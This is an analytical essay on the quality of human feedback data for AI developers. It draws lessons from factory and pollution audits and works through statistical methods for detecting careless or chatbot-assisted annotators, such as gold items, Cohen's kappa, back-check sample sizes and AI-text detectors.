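Labeling vendors are in a similar position to garment suppliers. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies. SOMO identified at least 30 vendors that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia, including 18 that supply Amazon. One technology company accounted for 48% of one vendor's profits. The large buyers contract with several vendors at once, which lets them look for the best price and leave quickly. Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen after American data workers demanded a raise from $10 to $14 an hour.

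When a vendor depends on one customer, that customer's contract is very valuable to it, which gives it a reason both to do good work and to conceal bad work. The contract is worth less if the customer might leave anyway. In the calculation above, a supplier that expects to lose the contract next month whatever it does has little reason to forgo $100,000 today.

Dias also gives the clearest account of how pressure changes the work itself. In 2023 and 2024 she investigated the work of Brazilians who classified posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. Many posts were about complex subjects, such as politics or the floods that had devastated parts of Brazil. The workers earned about 10 cents a post and had to judge 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. They received $3.50 for an hour they completed successfully and in many cases nothing. Under this pressure, and without proper guidelines,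 workers often used ChatGPT to classify the posts.

These workers were classifying content rather than comparing two chatbot answers, and Dias doesn't report how many used ChatGPT or how often it was wrong. Appen and Meta declined to answer her questions about training and pay, although Appen has since told SOMO that it introduced fair pay rates in 2025. Still, workers have a clear incentive to use a chatbot, because nobody can check a claim about flood relief in 90 seconds and a chatbot will give an answer in five. Annotators can't supply independent human judgment at the speed and price the buyer wants.

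Piece rates reward annotators for rushing. Suppose an annotator gets $1 for each comparison. Reading both answers properly takes five minutes, which comes to $12 an hour, while picking the longer one takes one minute and comes to $60 an hour. The vendor's threat to remove careless annotators deters them only if they stand to lose enough future work to outweigh the extra pay.

Sudden closures make the threat of removal a weaker deterrent. Suppose an annotator could save $150 worth of time a week by being careless, with a 5% chance each week that the vendor notices and removes them. If the project will probably bring them another $6,000, the expected loss is $300, which is more than the $150 they would gain. If they hear a rumor that the project will close within a month, with $1,200 left to earn, the expected loss falls to $60, and carelessness becomes worthwhile. An auditor might therefore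 look most closely at feedback from the last weeks of a project, at least when annotators could tell it was about to close.

Annotators have reason to expect little from the future. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 66% of American data workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. With eight unpaid hours added, that worker would earn less than $12 an hour.

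The problem appears to be worse in Latin America. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators there between May and August 2025, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Most also had another job. The sample is tiny, and Mushro is affiliated with a labeling vendor, Sapien AI. The article describes a Venezuelan mother who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. because all the tasks may be gone 15 minutes later. Even if she gets one, whether she is paid depends on how reviewers rate her work. An annotator in that position will take any task, including ones she doesn't understand.

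Unpaid training could make feedback better or worse. Annotators who trained unpaid to qualify for a project have more to lose if they are dismissed, so they may work more carefully. But people are also likely to skim guidelines they aren't paid to read, and those with better options will go elsewhere.

### Does better pay produce better labels?

All this makes it plausible that low pay and short deadlines lead to bad feedback. Researchers have tested parts of the idea on other kinds of online work, and the results are less clear than the workers' accounts suggest.

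Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), offered people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk different rates for sorting images and solving word puzzles. Those who earned more did more tasks, but they didn't do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. The pay structure did affect quality. People paid only for finishing a whole puzzle did better work, for less money, than people paid for each word.

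Paying for accuracy can help. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work raised quality on some tasks but not on others. They concluded that a bonus works only when trying harder leads to a better answer. Trying harder probably does help when comparing two long answers about tax law, at least for someone who knows tax law. But a vendor can pay for accuracy only if it can measure accuracy, and it often can't when the two answers are close in quality.

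Time limits don't always do harm either. Eddy Maddalena and colleagues report in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016) that online workers were better at judging whether documents were relevant to a search when they had a time limit. The best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document, perhaps because the limit kept workers' attention on the task.

None of these experiments involved comparing chatbot answers, and the tasks were short and simple. Thirty seconds may be enough to tell whether a page is about hurricanes, but an engineer on the Marlin project needed about an hour to compare two pieces of code. Experiments that change the pay after people have signed up also can't show how pay affects who signs up. A specialist nurse won't apply for a job at $3.50 an hour, and a later bonus won't give the people who do apply a specialist nurse's knowledge.

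The evidence counts against treating a high hourly rate as proof of good feedback. An annotator can click at random at $60 an hour, or may be conscientious at $6. An auditor can learn less from the rate than from what the annotator gets paid for, how long a careful judgment takes, and whether the vendor's deadline allows that much time. A vendor could measure the last two directly by randomly assigning annotators to two groups, giving one group twice as long for the same comparisons, and having experts judge a sample of the work without knowing which group it came from.

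## What made factory audits and compliance better?

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution control. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as clothing suppliers often do. Years later, four economists and the state's pollution regulator tested a different arrangement.

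### Auditors who gain by telling the truth

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which covered all 473 plants that had to file these audits in two industrial regions. Most were textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

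Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid every auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew how likely a repeat reading was but not when one would happen.

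In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They calculated the gap between each auditor's readings and the back-checks, adjusted it for how much each pollutant normally varies, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles at these plants as above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

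Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in about 29% of readings, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came largely from the rules rather than from better auditors joining the trial.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

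The likely reason is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times. The size of the reduction is also uncertain, because it depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. The estimate shrank to 0.14 when the researchers capped the top 0.5% of readings and to 0.11 when they capped the top 1%, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

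More inspections alone achieved less. In a parallel experiment, the researchers increased the regulator's own visits from roughly two to four a year. In the preliminary results they reported to the trial's funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

The main weakness of the audit trial is that the researchers tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay only as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks a well-paid auditor, a plant can still offer a bribe, and an auditor who needs the plant's business next year can still profit from being lenient. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it helped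 on its own, but the researchers didn't randomize its introduction.

Having an independent party pay for audits probably isn't enough by itself, since Short and colleagues found that social auditors reported only slightly more violations when the buyer paid instead of the supplier.

The Gujarat method is harder to apply to human feedback because a second engineer can measure the true level of pollution, while a value judgment may not have a correct answer. Suppose careful annotators split 55 to 45 between two chatbot answers. Two of them, judging independently, will agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). A careful annotator and someone clicking at random will agree 50% of the time, so one back-check on such a close pair reveals almost nothing about either person. Back-checks are much more useful for questions of fact, such as whether the person working today is the one who passed the identity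 check.

### A threat that suppliers believe

A clothing brand can't close a plant, as the Gujarat regulator could, but it can stop placing orders. A policy change at Gap, the American clothing company, made it possible to measure how much that threat matters.

Gap's auditors visit each factory about once a year and check for more than 700 kinds of violations. A formula turns the results into a score, and factories below a fixed threshold fail. Until 2016, Gap helped failing factories fix their problems but rarely stopped buying from them. From mid-2016, its purchasing managers also warned failing factories that they would lose Gap's business if they didn't improve. Gap dropped more than 40% of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations*.

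Amengual and Distelhorst studied 1,366 of Gap's factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. Factories that fail differ from those that pass in many ways, so the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compared factories that barely failed with factories that barely passed. Chance largely decides which side of the threshold these factories land on. A power cut can cause illegal overtime that week, or a worker may leave boxes in front of an exit on the day of the audit. Even the auditors don't know the score until they enter their findings at the office. The two groups should be alike except for the failing grade, so a difference in their next scores shows the effect of failing.

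| Gap's policy and the factories compared | Effect of a failing grade on the next score, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Help only, 2010–2014 | −1.2 | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| Help and a threat, 2016–2019 | +11.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 |
| Help and a threat, suppliers for under 6 years | +3.8 | −10.8 to 18.4 |
| Help and a threat, suppliers for 6 years or more | +25.9 | 9.6 to 42.3 |
| Help and a threat, independent audits only | +29.3 | 5.5 to 53.1 |

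A failing grade made no detectable difference without the threat, but with it, the next score rose by 0.8 standard deviations and the factory was 22 percentage points more likely to pass. The published version of the study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025), adds that suppliers improved most if they faced strong competition or had worked with Gap for a long time. A factory that has supplied Gap for years probably expects to keep getting orders, so it has more to lose.

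These factories might simply have become better at hiding violations. To test this, Amengual and Distelhorst looked separately at audits by Better Work, a joint program of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. Its auditors come unannounced, in pairs, and generally don't know how Gap calculates its grades. These audits also showed a large improvement, but that estimate is based on only 38 audits. Unannounced visits make it harder to hide evidence at the last minute, but a factory can still keep false payroll records all year.

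Another weakness is that Gap introduced the threat everywhere at about the same time, so something else that changed around 2016 could explain part of the difference. Gap is also an unusually important customer, often buying more than a third of a factory's output, so a small brand that made the same threat might get no response.

The threat didn't produce full compliance either. Factories that failed an audit under the new policy averaged 21.6 violations at that audit and 16.3 at the next. They made more progress on the worst violations, which fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory.

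Buyers may be quicker to punish bad factories than to reward good ones. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* describes a retailer with a strong reputation for labor standards. The retailer dropped factories with poor records but didn't give more orders to factories that improved. If anything, factories whose standards worsened tended to get more orders.

### A contract that binds the buyers

Gap could drop its threat whenever it needed clothes from a failing factory. Brands that joined the Bangladesh Accord gave up much of that freedom. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* describes the Accord as a legally binding five-year agreement between brands and trade unions, signed in May 2013.

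Unions and campaigners had proposed a similar agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse, but only two companies signed it: PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo. Gap negotiated for months and then refused because it didn't want binding commitments, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). After the collapse, a campaign that first targeted H&M brought in many more companies, and more than 200 eventually signed.

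The companies paid for a shared inspection program, with the larger ones contributing more. A committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives oversaw it, so neither the factory nor any single brand chose the inspector. Engineers checked each building's structure, wiring and fire safety, then published their findings with a list of repairs and deadlines. The brands had to agree on commercial terms that let factories afford the repairs, such as by paying higher prices or arranging loans.

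If a factory still refused to make repairs after several warnings, every company in the Accord had to stop buying from it. A factory that ignored Gap's threat might have replaced Gap with another brand, but a factory that the Accord excluded lost all the signatories as customers at once. A related agreement, outlined in Maquila Solidarity Network's *Core Principles of BFBSA*, made dropping a supplier a last resort and required companies to avoid significantly reducing their total production in Bangladesh.

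The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, welcomed the binding agreement but criticized the drafting of its arbitration clause. The unions still used the clause to bring cases against two brands in 2016, and one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) argues that the Accord brought sweeping changes to building safety even while buyers kept pushing prices down. It attributes this to the Accord's legal force, workers' share in running it, and buyers' duty to leave unsafe suppliers. By September 2019, factories had completed about 90% of the repairs identified in their first inspections, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. More than 1,100 factories had completed over 90% of their repairs, but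 only 254 had finished them all. These figures are good evidence of physical improvement, because an engineer can check whether a factory has installed a fire door.

The effect on wages and jobs is much less certain. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) used six rounds of Bangladesh's labor force survey to compare garment workers with other workers, in garment districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Garment workers' conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and their wages rose by about 10%. A 2020 draft with the same title instead compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries, and found that women's wages rose at first but were at least 20% lower by 2016. Both versions show better conditions, but the result for wages seems to depend on the comparison group.

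In *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) built a "synthetic" Bangladesh, a weighted combination of comparison cases chosen to follow the country's garment industry before the disaster. They estimate that the response to Rana Plaza left the industry with 33.3% fewer factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer jobs by 2017 than the synthetic version. Bossavie and colleagues note in their draft that total garment employment did not visibly fall, but the two findings could both be right if employment stopped growing. If jobs in the synthetic version grew by about 9% a year, flat employment would be 28% lower after four years, and the industry had grown faster than that for decades.

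None of these studies isolates the Accord's effects. Bangladesh raised the garment industry's minimum wage soon after the collapse, and a group of mostly American companies set up a rival program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with weaker commitments. Factories also paid for most of the repairs, despite the brands' promise to make them affordable, and that expense may explain some of the lost jobs.

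The Accord began work in Pakistan in 2023, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*. Few industries have copied it, though. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* concludes that no alternative to private auditing, including enforceable agreements with brands, has grown to a significant scale.

### Publishing the results

The Accord published its inspection reports as one part of a larger system. The effect of publication is easier to study separately in Cambodia, where Better Work's program stopped publishing and later resumed. Every garment exporter in the country has to take part in the program. It named factories and their violations until 2006, and resumed in 2014 with a public database covering 21 critical issues at each factory.

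Debra Ang and colleagues found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (2012) that compliance kept improving after the program stopped naming factories, but more slowly. Raymond Robertson found in *Lights On* (2020) that the return of disclosure increased compliance.

The two changes together are stronger evidence than either alone, but neither study used random assignment. Cambodia had earned larger American import quotas by improving working conditions, and that incentive disappeared at the end of 2004. The global financial crisis reduced orders a few years after disclosure stopped. Either event could have slowed progress. Factories may also concentrate on the issues the public can see, and the benefit of disclosure depends on buyers who worry about their reputation.

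### Giving workers a part in the checking

An inspector visits a factory for a day or two, while workers are there all year. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored the law. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested what happened when buyers enforced the law.

Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers, including Walmart and Target, and 84 of their suppliers, which employed nearly 92,000 people. She randomly chose half the factories to start first. The Alliance gave committees at these factories some training and spent six months checking, through reports, calls and visits, that the factories were following the law. The other half went through the same process later.

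After about five months, compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the first group. Its committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. A safety index, which included an independent checklist of physical conditions, was 0.16 standard deviations higher. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care was 15–16% lower. There was no apparent harm to wages or employment, and any productivity loss was probably no more than about 3%.

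Injuries recorded in the factories' official registers rose slightly, and most of the increase was in minor injuries. Fewer people visited the clinic, so the increase was most likely because workers reported a larger share of their accidents. Similarly, a labeling vendor that made it easier to report confusing guidelines would probably record more complaints even as its feedback improved. An auditor who only counted complaints would wrongly conclude that the vendor was getting worse.

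Random assignment also helps limit the bias from false answers. Boudreau explains in the study's supplement that misreporting biases the result only if the program changes how truthfully factories report. A stronger committee may well change this, so she relied most on things her team could observe.

The benefits were small and limited to well-managed factories. In badly managed ones, workers became less satisfied with their jobs. At the last visit, nine or ten months after the start, the committees were still more active, but the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant. The study was too small to measure effects on deaths or severe injuries. The Alliance helped fund the research, but Boudreau says that no sponsor could review or veto it.

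Workers have much more power in the Fair Food Program, which covers most of Florida's tomato farms. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization, created the program and signs binding contracts with buyers such as Walmart and McDonald's. The buyers pay a premium, originally a cent a pound, which goes toward workers' pay. Pickers used to earn about 50 cents for a 32-pound bucket, so the premium could add up to 32 cents a bucket. Buyers must also stop buying from any farm the program suspends.

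Workers teach other workers their rights during paid hours, and a 24-hour phone line takes complaints. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, investigates complaints and audits the farms. Its auditors aim to interview at least half the workers on a farm, whereas Gap's auditors interview between 5 and 50 workers at a supplier, and a typical Gap supplier has about 800.

The program has recorded many resolved complaints and disciplined supervisors in the state's tomato industry, where federal prosecutors had earlier found forced labor. But most of this evidence comes from the program itself or from researchers who studied it as a single case. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison with similar farms outside it. The program also began with advantages that are hard to reproduce, since the workers had already organized, most of the farms were in one state, and a few large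 companies bought much of the crop.

### What labeling vendors would need

The table ranks these remedies by how confident we can be that they caused an improvement. Ranking them by the size of the improvement would instead put Gap's threat well above Boudreau's committees.

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random auditors, central pay, back-checks and accuracy pay | Randomized trial with independent measurements | An independent payer and a measurable standard |
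| 2. Worker committees that buyers enforce | Randomized trial, but small effects | Capable managers and workers who can speak freely |
| 3. Threat to end orders | Strong comparison, but only one buyer | A buyer willing to lose a supplier |
| 4. Binding agreement among buyers | Clear record of repairs, but uncertain effects on wages and jobs | Rival buyers who accept shared duties |
| 5. Published results | Before-and-after comparisons in one country | Comparable results and buyers who care about them |
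| 6. Worker-run monitoring | Mostly the program's own records | Organized workers and buyers bound by contract |

AI developers have no equivalent of Gujarat's central fund. Several of them often use the same vendors, so they could create one by paying into a common pool and letting an outside body choose the auditor at random. A second team could repeat a fifth of the auditor's checks on who did the work, which guidelines the workers received and whether the platform paid them. But on close judgments, paying auditors for accuracy could reward them for guessing the majority view.

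Large developers can drop a vendor quickly because they buy from several at once. But Gap's threat worked on long-standing suppliers, whereas some labeling projects close within weeks. A developer could strengthen the threat by offering a two-year contract that it would end if the vendor lied about who did the work. It would also have to be willing to do without the data, which may be difficult if only one vendor has enough chemists.

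A binding agreement would deal with that problem, since a dishonest vendor couldn't just move to a rival developer. No such agreement appears to exist for human feedback. Developers would first have to tell one another, or at least a shared inspector, which vendors they use, and most keep this secret. That secrecy would also hinder a public database like Cambodia's. Publishing vendors' scores would also require a common way to measure them, because annotators agree more often on easy tasks than on hard ones.

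Annotators are less able to speak up than workers in the Fair Food Program. A platform can block an account without giving a reason, and people working alone at home have no obvious way to elect a committee. They could still tell an auditor a great deal about impossible deadlines or contradictory guidelines, where their interests match the developer's. They would probably say much less about their own shortcuts.

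## Can buyers detect bad feedback by testing the data itself?

Buyers can cheaply detect some kinds of bad feedback by testing the data, but these tests miss other kinds almost entirely. A preference comparison, like a finished shirt, doesn't show how it was made. Auditors have to visit a clothing factory to learn whether it employs 14-year-olds or locks its fire exits, but an AI developer could do much of its testing without entering the vendor's offices. It can give the same two answers to another person, hide the first person's choice, and see whether the second person agrees.

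### Items with known answers

The cheapest test is to mix gold items, which are tasks with known answers, in with the real ones. Suppose careful annotators get 95% of gold items right, and the buyer requires 16 right out of 20. A careful annotator passes 99.7% of the time, while someone who answers every item at random passes 0.6% of the time. But an annotator who answers only a fifth of the items at random still passes about 86% of the time.

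Gold items need answers that nobody disputes, so they tend to be easy. An annotator who rejects obvious nonsense and guesses on everything else will do well on them. This is a serious gap because, in Wu's experiment, errors on close pairs did the most damage to a reward model. Annotators can also learn to recognize gold items. A team that runs 40 accounts may see the same item 40 times, so the buyer has to keep writing new ones.

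Chatbots can usually answer gold items too. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones on the platforms Prolific and Mechanical Turk to find out how to detect AI use. All three chatbots they tested answered the survey's reading-comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of the participants they suspected of using AI did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Gold items can therefore still catch chatbot users who don't bother to use the chatbot on them.

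Buyers can also write gold items that test for a particular bias. To look for flattery, a buyer could write requests in which the user gets a fact wrong, and pair each with one answer that politely agrees and one that corrects the mistake. The correction is the right answer, so any annotator who chooses wrongly errs toward flattery. The method doesn't extend to moral questions, where the buyer would first have to decide who is right.

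### Agreement, and what chance explains

Buyers can measure inter-annotator agreement without knowing the correct answers, but the raw percentage of matches can be misleading. Suppose two annotators judge the same 1,000 answers and each marks 50 as harmful. They agree that 20 are harmful and 920 are not, so they agree 94% of the time. If each had picked 50 answers at random, they would still have agreed about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

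Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here, chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which is much weaker agreement than the raw 94% suggests.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) gives a real example by comparing two programs for detecting AI-written text, Pangram and GPTZero. They agreed on 88.2% of 1,000 articles, labeling 490 as human and 392 as AI. The researchers had chosen the sample so that Pangram's labels were half human and half AI, which makes chance agreement 50% and kappa 0.76. The raw agreement is lower than in the harm example, but kappa is twice as high.

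In preference comparisons, vendors can randomize the order of the two answers, which makes chance agreement about 50%. If two careful annotators agree 75% of the time, their kappa is then 0.5.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for copying. Suppose half of a vendor's annotators paste every comparison into the same chatbot and accept its choice, so they always agree with one another. If careful annotators agree with one another and with the chatbot 75% of the time, the copying raises overall agreement from 75% to 81% and kappa from 0.50 to 0.63. A buyer who chose vendors by kappa would prefer this vendor to one whose annotators were all careful.

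Unusually high agreement can therefore be a warning sign. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the answers that Xu and Malkin suspected of being AI-written averaged 0.54 with one another, compared with 0.35 for the rest. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about AI use by online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed it in their own studies, about a third named high similarity between workers as a clue. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to help fill in the survey.)

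A buyer could look for copying by giving the same comparisons to popular chatbots and checking how often each annotator's answers match theirs. If a careful annotator matches a chatbot 75% of the time, they would match it 20 times in a row only about 0.3% of the time. The buyer would have to use comparisons where the choice is close, since everyone agrees on easy ones. A cheating annotator could defeat the test by occasionally overruling the chatbot.

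### How many back-checks does it take?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much a buyer can learn from blind back-checks by an independent expert or panel. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The chance that the annotator agrees with the expert who repeats the work is

(1 + *c*η) / 2

where *c* measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. If *c* is 0.5, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 75% of the time. If 20% of the labels are random, η is 0.8 and agreement drops to 70%.

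Whether a buyer can detect a drop of five points depends on how many comparisons the panel repeats. Suppose the buyer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing a careful vendor and wants an 80% chance of catching the careless one. The standard formula, in which 1.645 and 0.842 are the cutoffs of the normal distribution for those two risks, gives

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / 0.05)² ≈ 480

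At five minutes each, 480 comparisons take one person a 40-hour week. If the panel has to repeat programming tasks like those on the Marlin project, at $280 each, the total cost is about $134,000. The 480 comparisons are enough only if the buyer already knows the 75% benchmark. If the buyer also has to measure the benchmark, by having its own careful annotators do the same kind of work, it needs nearly 1,000 comparisons from each group.

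The number also depends heavily on how close the comparisons are. The table applies the same formula to three kinds of pairs in which most careful people prefer an honest answer to a flattering one. The last column covers a different problem, in which a fifth of the annotators always choose the flattering answer. To detect them, the buyer compares how often the vendor's annotators pick the flattering answer with how often careful people do.

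| How careful people split | Agreement with panel, everyone careful | Agreement with panel, 20% random | Checks to detect random labels | Checks to detect 20% who always flatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 85 to 15 | 75% | 70% | 480 | 30 |
| 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60% | 2,300 | 60 |
| 55 to 45 | 50.5% | 50.4% | 1.5 million | 130 |

Detecting random clicking on the closest pairs is impractical, because the buyer would need about 15,000 checks even if the panel were so large that its majority always matched the majority of careful people. Shared bias does more harm to a reward model than random clicking, but it is much easier to find if the buyer knows where to look. The buyer has to suspect a particular bias, such as a preference for flattery, pick out the requests where it is possible, and know what careful people choose there. If such requests make up 5% of an order, sampling the whole order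 at random takes about 20 times as many checks as sampling only those requests.

Back-checks work better on a vendor than on a single annotator. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three public datasets, even in the best case, an expert would have to repeat between 100 and 500 comparisons to judge one annotator reasonably well. On a fourth dataset, with clearer pairs, far fewer would be enough. If an annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a buyer who can afford this many expert checks could, they point out, just hire the experts to do the work, but the buyer would then need a way to check the experts.

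### Many accounts or many items?

A buyer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to spread its checks across accounts. Suppose 2% of a vendor's accounts are wholly fraudulent, and the buyer can afford to check 300 items. If it takes ten items from each of 30 randomly chosen accounts, the chance that at least one of those accounts is fraudulent is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. If it takes one item from each of 300 accounts, the chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%.

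A fraudulent account can be sampled and still go undetected, because a random click matches the panel half the time. One comparison per account therefore reveals almost nothing about who is clicking at random. Sampling one comparison from each of many accounts makes sense for questions that one item can settle, such as whether the registered person was working at that moment.

Even with ten items per account, a buyer would flag many honest annotators. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 annotators, each with one account, and 20 of them click at random while the other 980 agree with the panel 75% of the time. If the buyer flags everyone who matches the panel on five or fewer of the ten items, it will catch about 12 of the random clickers but also flag about 77 honest annotators. A flag would justify checking more of an annotator's work, but not dismissing them.

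### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper method, giving annotators some of the same comparisons again later. This avoids having to find an expert who shares the annotator's taste. If a careful person repeats their own choice 95% of the time, someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the items will repeat theirs 86% of the time. By the formula above, about 50 repeated items would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 480, no matter how evenly other people split on them.

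Careful annotators may be less consistent than that. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 cases from PRISM, a public dataset, in which the same annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. If careful annotators repeat their choices only 80% of the time, the buyer needs about 290 repeated items, which is still fewer than 480.

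The test also misses bad annotators who are consistent. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time, and someone who asks the same chatbot usually will too. An annotator may also recognize a comparison and remember what they chose.

### Speed, copying and other traces

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use named unusually fast work as a sign of it. However, the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbot users are faster. A speed check is still useful for catching people who click without reading.

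Copying and pasting was a better clue. Xu and Malkin suspected anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. In otherwise identical surveys, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. But Xu and Malkin never learned who had used AI, so the error rate is unknown. The copy-and-paste checks would also have missed anyone who photographed the screen and retyped the chatbot's answer.

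Counting how often people left the survey page worked badly. Judged against the copying record, it classified 80% of these 199 participants correctly, but flagging nobody would have been right for 77% of them, because Xu and Malkin suspected only 46.

Trying to block AI use can make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were junk, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. They also found that 14% of responses arrived without any keystroke records, perhaps because participants had tampered with the page. Simply asking workers not to use AI may work better with honest ones. When the survey on Prolific included such a request, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none, though a change that small could be chance.

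Preference comparisons leave fewer of these traces, because the annotator has nothing to paste back.

### Can software recognize AI writing?

When annotators write critiques or example answers, the buyer can run the text through an AI-text detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on the abstracts of 642 academic papers. The abstracts from 2013 to 2015 predate modern chatbots, so they are almost certainly human work. The researchers also had an AI model rewrite abstracts or compose new ones from the articles, then ran the output through a "humanizer", a program that alters AI text to evade detection. The table gives the results for AI versions of papers from 2023 to 2025.

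| Error | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a human abstract from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Missed AI text, rewrites and new abstracts together | 13.5% | 38.4% |
| Missed a new abstract that AI wrote from the article | 2.7% | 14.9% |
| Missed AI text after a humanizer altered it | 96.6% | 96.1% |

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) had even better results with text that nobody had tried to disguise. Both detectors correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts.

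These results show that detectors now rarely mistake unedited human writing for AI text, although the document Cox obtained forbids reviewers on OpenAI projects from using them on the grounds that they are unreliable. Their main weakness is missing AI text, because anyone willing to use a humanizer can beat them. A buyer who relied on them would catch only careless cheats.

The more texts an honest annotator submits, the more likely a detector is to falsely flag at least one. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports this effect for applicants who submit several essays. It also finds that GPTZero produces roughly ten times as many false positives if the user counts "mixed" texts as AI and accepts low-confidence verdicts. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts and its mistakes are independent, an honest annotator who writes 50 critiques has a 22% chance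 of at least one flag. Finding zero errors in 200 human texts can't rule out a false positive rate of 0.5%, or even 1%.

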